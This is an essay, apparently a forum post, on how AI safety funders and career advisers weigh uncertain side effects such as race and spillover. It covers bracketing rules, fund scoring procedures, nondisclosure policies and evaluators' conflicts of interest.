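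Someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive can ignore the doubt about what benevolent humans would do with the future, but she still has to consider whether control work could raise the risk of a takeover or some other catastrophe. If a year's delay removes 2 percentage points of risk, control work that prevented nothing would have to bring AI forward by six months to raise the risk by 1 point. Habryka's highest guess for how far ChatGPT as a whole brought AI forward was 16 weeks. One project is unlikely to bring AI forward by six months, but it is also unlikely to lower the risk by 2 points. Whether she is clueless depends only on whether the harm could exceed the benefit, not on how large either is.

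A funder therefore doesn't need bracketing if she can set an upper limit on the harm. The earlier calculation did this for a project with a direct effect of 1 percentage point, and the benefit exceeded the harm even if the project brought AI forward by 16 weeks. DiGiovanni would reply that the funder's limit covers only the harms she has thought of, and that the catch-all still contains the others.

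### Acting on a best guess

Many people who fund AI safety would answer that a rough best estimate is good enough to act on. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill said they did not think any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which $100 spent on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. Kollin and colleagues quote this claim and consider it overconfident. They list ways efforts against catastrophe can backfire. For example, fewer nuclear weapons might weaken deterrence, and publicity about a catastrophic risk can show malicious people what is possible.

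One reader of DiGiovanni's series thought some of his backfire stories were implausible. If people search hard for a serious mechanism and fail to find one, that is some evidence that none exists. This is a fair reply to the catch-all, but it doesn't help much with spillover and race effects, because people have searched for mechanisms there and found several plausible ones.

*The Learning Trap* describes another, more pragmatic reply, which is that agents who act on a precise best guess do better than agents who treat their options as incomparable. This is plausible where people learn how their guesses turned out. In *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*, Clifton (2025) trusts his instincts about walking blindly into a road because he has a model of traffic that fits the evidence. But if pressed for the chance of an AI catastrophe, he would say "maybe 10-90%", and he thinks it more honest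 to point to the pile of considerations and shrug.

Two other proposals keep every effect in the valuation without requiring a single best guess. Both won prizes in the Forum's competition in August 2026, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Magnus Vinding proposed comparing options by degree. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Both projects in the table of two cases have totals from −2.9 to +6.1, with a midpoint of 1.6 and a half-width of 4.5. Compared with doing nothing, which has a value of exactly zero, each project scores 0.36. A score above 1 would mean that every distribution favoured the project.

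This measure is closer to what a sensible funder might do, but it depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the worst race effect were −9 instead of −5, the midpoint would be −0.4, which would count slightly against the project. Clifton, one of the competition's judges, objected that the boundaries of people's beliefs are too fuzzy for such a score to mean much.

Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, argued that the funder can at least discard any option that is not the best on at least one distribution. Under standard assumptions, some random choice among the other options beats it on every distribution. In the table of three projects at the start, both advisers rank the post at a safety-focused lab second, with the optimist giving it 20 points and the pessimist −2. A lottery that picks the campaign 70% of the time and the grant 30% is better than the post on both views, with an expected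 20.2 points for the optimist and −1.4 for the pessimist.

That still leaves the grant and the campaign. Thornley would let her choose either, since each is best on one adviser's numbers. Clifton called this a very thin form of support. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution and terrible on another, with the second favouring leaving and campaigning for a pause.

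The three judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Two of them co-wrote the bracketing paper, and the competition was about DiGiovanni's argument, so their verdict is weak evidence about who is right.

### Bracketing reasons instead of people

Before the paper came out, Clifton had described a looser idea that comes much closer to what evaluators do. It sorts the reasons for and against an option, where the paper's rule sorts locations:

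*weight of an option = weight of its direct reasons + weight of its flow-through reasons*

Flow-through reasons concern indirect consequences. If these reasons conflict and nobody has a principled way to weigh them, Clifton suggests giving the whole set a weight of zero. A funder could then keep the +2 and ignore the race effect, even when both fall on the same people.

Clifton stresses that this doesn't mean the indirect effects cancel out. Suppose the funder learns that her campaign will also calm one rival slightly, which is worth +0.1. If she believed that the race effects exactly cancelled, she would now have to add 0.1. But if she can't weigh them, the set probably still gets zero, because she still can't tell whether the effects are good or bad overall after such a small improvement.

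What is missing is a principled way to divide up the reasons. Kollin and colleagues mention an extension to reasons only as a possibility for later work. If one applies their three steps to reasons instead of locations, the verdict depends on how the funder writes her list:

| Reasons on the list | Maximal bracket-sets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect (+2); race effect (−5 to +4) | The direct effect | Fund the project |
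| Direct effect (+2); rivals speed up (−5 to −1); rivals copy the safeguards (0 to +5) | The direct effect with the copying, in favour; the speeding up, against | No ranking |
| Effect on the chance of catastrophe (−3 to +6) | None | No ranking |

All three lists describe the same project. The funder gets the answer she wants only if she keeps the direct effect separate and groups all the race effects together. DiGiovanni raised the same problem about bednets. A donor can say that she is sure the nets save lives and is clueless about the rest. She could equally say that she is sure the nets make one vast and happy future less likely by raising extinction risk, and is clueless about the rest.

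*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a competition essay published under a pseudonym, answers that individual people are the natural units because altruistic reasons come from them. The essay defends a version of the rule in which the funder first drops every person about whom she is clueless and then adds up the effects on the rest. Kollin and colleagues reject this version, objecting that it can favour an option with a total value of 11 over one with a total of 20, even when she knows both totals. This happens when only one person's gain is clear and the larger gains will go to one of two others, but nobody knows which. Impartial Partially accepts this result, since only the person with the clear gain has grounds for complaint.

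Mogensen was not convinced. If we use the name Twiggy for whoever would get the 20, the option with the lower total is certainly worse for Twiggy, so the answer depends on how we pick out persons. DiGiovanni moved somewhat towards the view in Impartial Partially, though he thinks moments in a person's life are more plausible units than whole persons. He still doubts that any well-motivated version will give much guidance.

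Neither version of the paper's rule lets us set aside the race effect when it falls on the same people as the direct effect. Clifton's looser idea does, but it relies on a division of reasons that nobody has justified. He admits that the boundary between reasons people can and can't weigh won't always be clear, but replies that precise and imprecise probabilities also involve arbitrary choices. He adds that he is not fully convinced of the idea himself.

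It is also unclear how much weight a bracketed verdict deserves. DiGiovanni doubts that it is as urgent as a verdict based on effects that actually cancel, because he still cares about the effects he has set aside. Impartial Partially compares this to ordinary uncertainty. If an act saves one life and has an equal chance of enormous benefit and enormous harm, most people think they should save the life, and the gamble doesn't make doing so feel less urgent. But a funder who ranks projects needs more than a reason to act. Suppose one grant has direct effects worth 10 and side effects between −50 and +50, while another has direct effects worth 9 and no side effects. If she brackets the side effects as reasons, the first grant wins by one point, and the ranking ignores the difference in risk.

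### Paying to find out

A funder who has bracketed an effect might still be able to learn about it. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for sequences of decisions may fail to recommend gathering information that would change the bracket-sets, even when gathering it seems clearly required.

In the earlier example of a project whose race effect falls on the same people, suppose the effect will be either −5 or +4, and the funder's probabilities for +4 range from 0 to 1. She could find out which it is in advance through a study that imposes a loss of 0.05 on the other people. If the effect is −5, she can cancel a project that would have done 3 units of harm to the people she wants to protect. If it is +4, the only loss from the study is the 0.05.

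The study is better than funding the project at once for the people she wants to protect, except on the distribution that makes +4 certain, where it makes no difference to them. It is slightly worse for everyone else. She is clueless about which option is better for everyone taken together, because she has not ruled out that +4 is certain and the study a waste. The two groups therefore form conflicting maximal bracket-sets, and the rule permits her to skip the study.

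The gap closes quickly in this example. If all her distributions give −5 a chance of at least 2%, the study is better in total on every one of them, and she doesn't need to bracket anything. Real studies of race effects are far less decisive, so they may leave her as clueless as before about the same people, but she isn't clueless about the people who bear the studies' cost. A rule that discards what she can't assess may therefore never give her a reason to improve her assessment.

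## How do funders and career advisers handle these effects?

Grantmakers have little time to study side effects. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. With 250 working days in a year, that leaves about eight days for each million dollars granted. Money that nobody has time to investigate usually goes unspent for another year. Funders therefore rely on judgment and rules of thumb, which differ a good deal between organisations.

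### What funders tell applicants and donors

The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund describes the clearest veto in *Our grantmaking process*. It tries to "screen out grants with a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks", and is especially worried about work that significantly speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe.

The ARM Fund's scoring can weaken its veto. One manager assesses an application and scores it from −5 to +5, other managers add their own scores, and the grant passes if the average exceeds about 2.5 to 3. If three managers give +5 and a fourth, who thinks the grant would do harm, gives −2, the average is 3.25 and the grant passes. The published process gives the fourth manager no separate right to block it.

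The ARM Fund grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million before it closed in 2026. Caleb Parikh, who leads the ARM Fund, wrote that many of the projects funders reject are ones they consider harmful or that have little upside. So he thought that judgments about harm affected funding decisions, though he did not quantify the harm.

EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund. The launch announcement doesn't mention spillover, race effects or harmful grants. It tells donors that "most grants will return little or nothing" and that occasional great successes will make up for the rest. The ARM Fund also accepts a high rate of failure, but it warns that a bad grant, unlike a failed start-up, can leave the world worse off than no grant. This difference matters a lot when a fund relies on rare successes.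 If one grant in twenty yields 100 units of benefit and the others yield nothing, the average benefit is 5 units per grant. If each of the other 19 instead does 6 units of harm, the total harm is 114 units, which exceeds the benefit.

The new fund may be more careful in practice, because Parikh advises it and it has promised quarterly reports. Giving What We Can lists it as an option for donors in *Effective Altruism Funds* but has not yet evaluated it.

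Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. The foundation cited the danger of misaligned AI agents near human level and the danger that today's safety methods will fail on superintelligence, both of which concern the direct effect. Some of the work it invited could clearly cause spillover, such as using interpretability for capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. In another call, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better evaluations of AI capabilities, including harder benchmarks, which developers could use as training targets. Its staff discuss their biggest concerns with applicants for larger grants, so they may well consider spillover then.

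In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, for research on safe AI systems. It explicitly excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising standard performance scores. This rule would have allowed the work on induction heads, and critics objected that a project could satisfy it and still produce insights more useful for capabilities than for safety.

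The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises giving by Jaan Tallinn and other donors, largely lets individual assessors decide how to weigh these effects. Funders' priorities guide the assessors, who are free to depart from them. According to the fund, assessors in a round it ran alongside another funder, Lightspeed Grants, estimated the "marginal utility" of giving to each organisation. If an assessor worries about spillover, that estimate includes the concern, and a donor can't separate it out.

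EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much to defer to each evaluator. A funder who worries about an AI race can give more weight to evaluators who share that worry.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, directed more than $1 million to work on frontier AI risks in the first half of 2026. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) justifies this by saying those risks are "no longer hypothetical". That is a reason to fund the field, but donors can't use it to identify the projects with the worst side effects.

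### Advice about jobs

Career advisers have written more about acceleration than most funders have. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023, updated August 2024) gives a rule of thumb against any work that has faster progress towards transformative AI as "a primary effect". The charity doesn't consider the rule decisive in every case. It would steer people away from most jobs at frontier AI companies, including building larger models, sales and human resources, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to want the company to succeed. It recommends some jobs in safety, security and governance, and guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up AI.

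A rule about primary effects depends on the ratio of safety to capabilities, not the amount of each. Suppose one job produces 100 units of safety and 40 of capabilities, and another produces 1 unit of safety and 2 of capabilities. The rule permits only the first. But if each unit of capabilities does enough harm to cancel 3 units of safety, the permitted job has a net value of −20 units of safety, and the forbidden one −5.

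Part of the advice is also out of date. In 2024, 80,000 Hours reported that people generally saw work after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning, as less likely to speed up transformative AI than building larger models. Since then, reinforcement learning on checkable answers has made such work much more important. Someone who took a fine-tuning job because of that distinction could be doing important capabilities research.

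The charity doesn't estimate how much one employee speeds up AI, but it quotes an anonymous adviser who did. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would be an increase of about 1/6,000. The adviser thought the benefits of learning from the experience were likely to be much larger.

One researcher's tiny share of the field is less reassuring than it sounds, because one safety project also removes only a tiny share of the risk. If 10% more capabilities researchers speed up progress by 3%, as in the earlier rough estimate, then one more researcher, or 1/6,000 of the field, speeds it up by 0.005%. Over ten years this comes to a little over four hours. If a year's delay would remove 2 percentage points of risk, speeding up progress by four hours cancels the whole benefit of the funder's interpretability grant. The field has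 grown since 2021, so one researcher's share is now even smaller. 80,000 Hours is also wary of the adviser's argument, because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

### Keeping results back

Researchers can limit spillover themselves by not publishing. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning staff would publish a result only after an explicit decision to release it. MIRI feared that a better understanding of AI could help people build it, and wanted its researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share.

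Two years later, MIRI said that the research it had begun under this approach had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any acceleration, because that depends on what the results were. They also can't tell whether outside critics would have found the problems sooner. Meanwhile, donors had to judge the work mostly by the researchers' reputations.

Conjecture, a London start-up founded to work on alignment, published a more graded policy in 2022. It classed information as public, private or secret, and allowed fewer people to know it at each level. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed something similar for interpretability research, after H3 and Hyena had shown how its findings could help people design new models. They recommended publishing results most widely when they had little potential to advance capabilities, and sharing riskier results with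 a few trusted people first.

Whether to withhold a result depends on how much of its safety value would remain if it were withheld. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding would be worth 10 units of safety if everyone could use it but only 3 if it stayed inside one group, and that publishing it would also add 2 units of capabilities. If *X* is again the harm of one unit of capabilities, publishing is worth 10 − 2*X*, which is better than secrecy when *X* is below 3.5. Delaying publication makes more sense when the group that has the finding already includes most of the people who would use it for safety. But delay also makes it harder for students and newcomers to contribute, and a growing field needs them.

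Any such policy depends on someone foreseeing the danger. In 2022, a reviewer deciding whether to publish the work on induction heads would have had to guess that designers of a rival to the Transformer would use it to test their design. Blocking everything that might help someone would have left almost nothing to publish, which is roughly what happened at MIRI.

### A change of director

The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In January 2025 its executive director, Jesse Clifton, announced that he was stepping down. He had come to think that "we are clueless about the sign" of work meant to reduce s-risks, so it no longer made sense for him to lead an organisation devoted to it (Clifton, 2025). The other members of the conceptual research team, including Anthony DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view, but the rest of the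 staff and the board had not.

Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but continued the work. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict, and that this is a particular problem for s-risk work because the outcomes it tries to prevent are unlikely. If such an outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, no project can lower that chance by more than one in a thousand. A small, unintended effect on a more likely disaster could then outweigh the project's intended benefit.

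Clifton split his time between helping with the transition and working for Polaris Ventures, a funder where he would lead animal welfare grantmaking and help with AI-related grants. He thought animal welfare was more likely to be a good choice by his own standards, though he wasn't confident that it avoided the same problem. Polaris had not changed its views on cluelessness, but it was starting some small animal welfare grants to avoid depending on a single outlook.

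Clifton had believed for six years that this was the most important work in the world, and he gave up the leadership of an organisation he admired. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right, and colleagues who had heard the same arguments, often from him, reached the opposite conclusion. The Center also kept its donors. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $362,000 for the Center.

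### Four ways to decide on one grant

Suppose the funder is considering a $1 million grant for a public benchmark that measures how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. It would help governments and companies notice dangerous models, which she values at 12 points. Published scores might also lead developers to train for the test, which would do 14 points of harm (equal to about six hours of acceleration, if a year's delay removes 2 percentage points of risk). Or the scores might mostly make people more careful, a benefit of 6 points.

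Her alternative is a confidential testing service that reports only to regulators, with a direct effect of 8. It would draw developers away from public tests. That adds 6 points if public scores spur developers on, and subtracts 6 if public scores spread caution. The table shows the totals, all of them invented, on the assumption that half the money buys half the effect:

| Project | Direct effect | Total if scores spur developers | Total if scores spread caution |
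|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 12 | −2 | 18 |
| Confidential testing | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Half the money to each | 10 | 6 | 10 |

**If the funder omits the side effects,** she picks the benchmark, by 12 points to 8. If its scores spur developers, she does 2 points of harm and gives up 14 points of good. Omitting side effects also tends to select projects with more spillover than average, because a result that is very useful for safety is often useful to developers too.

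**One method is to put an upper bound on the side effects.** The funder estimates that they could do at most 14 points of harm, which would turn the grant's gain of 12 into a loss of 2. That would change her decision, so she can't safely leave them out. If she could show that the benchmark would bring AI forward by at most five hours, the harm would be at most about 11 points, and the grant would be slightly better than nothing even in the worst case. But nobody can measure the difference between five hours and six. A bound works well when the worst case is far from changing the decision, and it at least shows when that isn't so. It covers only the harms she has thought of, though, and it doesn't settle what she should do when the grant fails the test.

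The funder could **veto projects above a threshold**, rejecting any whose side effects might do more than 10 points of harm. She would then turn down the benchmark and pay for the testing service. But she would also reject a project with a direct effect of 100 because it might have a side effect of −14, and approve ten projects that might each do 9 points of harm, or 90 in total. She could allow more harm where the benefit is larger, but then she would be weighing harms against benefits, which the veto was meant to avoid.

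**The funder can split her money between the projects.** If she gives half to each, she gains at least 6 points whatever effect the scores have, which is better than the worst case of either project alone. This works because the two side effects depend in opposite ways on the same unknown, how developers react to public scores. Most collections of grants don't have that property. If ten safety projects all speed up AI by making it easier to sell, spreading money among them offers no protection. Half a benchmark may also be useless, so the funder may need enough money to pay for both projects in full.

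The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants look like a spread of this kind, but they more likely reflect disagreement among its assessors. In 2026 it recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and about $650,000 for Epoch AI, some of whose former staff now want to automate the whole economy. The fund does not describe these grants as a hedge, and it's far from obvious that Epoch does harm in just the circumstances where PauseAI does good.

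### Evaluators with a stake

Leaving side effects out is most dangerous when the evaluator gains from it. The two advisers described at the start put the side effects of a job at a safety-focused lab at +6 and −16. If the funder thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, the job is worth 9 points. If she leaves out all side effects, it is worth 14. If she counts the possible benefits but dismisses the possible harms as too speculative, it is worth 17. An evaluator who has shares in the lab, or friends who work there, may do this without noticing. Open Philanthropy's published case for its 2017 grant to OpenAI included the influence the foundation hoped to gain but did not mention a race effect that was no harder to estimate.

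Financial ties between AI safety funders and AI companies are common. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main early donor, led a $124 million investment round for Anthropic. He had mixed feelings because he liked the company's focus on safety but also thought "this is proliferation". He therefore invested despite noticing the race effect, which is better than overlooking it. Tallinn has also said that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is more needed in worlds where AI progresses faster. Investing in AI companies could thus be a hedge, but it also means he profits from the acceleration.

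80,000 Hours discloses Karnofsky's ties to its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and his wife's shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* lists staff from frontier labs among the fund's advisers. The evaluators are also not fully independent of one another. At one point the chairs of two funds at EA Funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, also worked for Open Philanthropy, as EA Funds acknowledged when it set out to separate the two organisations. If EA Funds and Open Philanthropy had agreed on a grant then, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

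A newer conflict of interest may be larger than any of these. EA Funds expects AI company employees to give away billions of dollars, and its announcement of the new fund cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned philanthropy. Much of the field's future income would then depend on the share prices of the companies whose effect on the race it has to judge, and advisers who told people not to work at those companies would be criticising their own most likely donors.

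The usual safeguards against conflicts of interest were designed for simpler problems, and neither of the two described here deals with shares in an AI company. The Center on Long-Term Risk's CLR Fund makes no grants to the Center itself or its affiliated projects. Oliver Habryka, who managed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, also runs the platform that will distribute much of the fund's remaining money, and the platform waived its fees on that sum to avoid the appearance of a conflict. One reader replied that fees matter less than where the money goes, because grantmakers in such a small field will inevitably fund friends and former colleagues.

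Some people have given up more to stay independent. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest, according to a participant in an online discussion. In the same discussion, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and whom Tallinn had wanted on Anthropic's board, responded to the suspicion that people close to the foundation go easy on AI companies. Writing as lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, he posted examples of staff and grantees criticising those companies in public, though he had to withdraw two names because the foundation had never funded their employer. The remaining examples show that people who depend on the foundation can speak freely, but not that its estimates of side effects are unbiased, because someone can criticise a company sincerely and still underestimate the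 harm done by a grant she wants to make.

An evaluator could reduce the bias by deciding which effects to leave out before she knows which projects this will favour. She could also ask someone who has no shares or friends in the companies involved, and isn't hoping for a donation, to set upper bounds on those effects. If a fund published these bounds with its grants, outsiders could check whether the bounds are always lowest for the companies its donors own.
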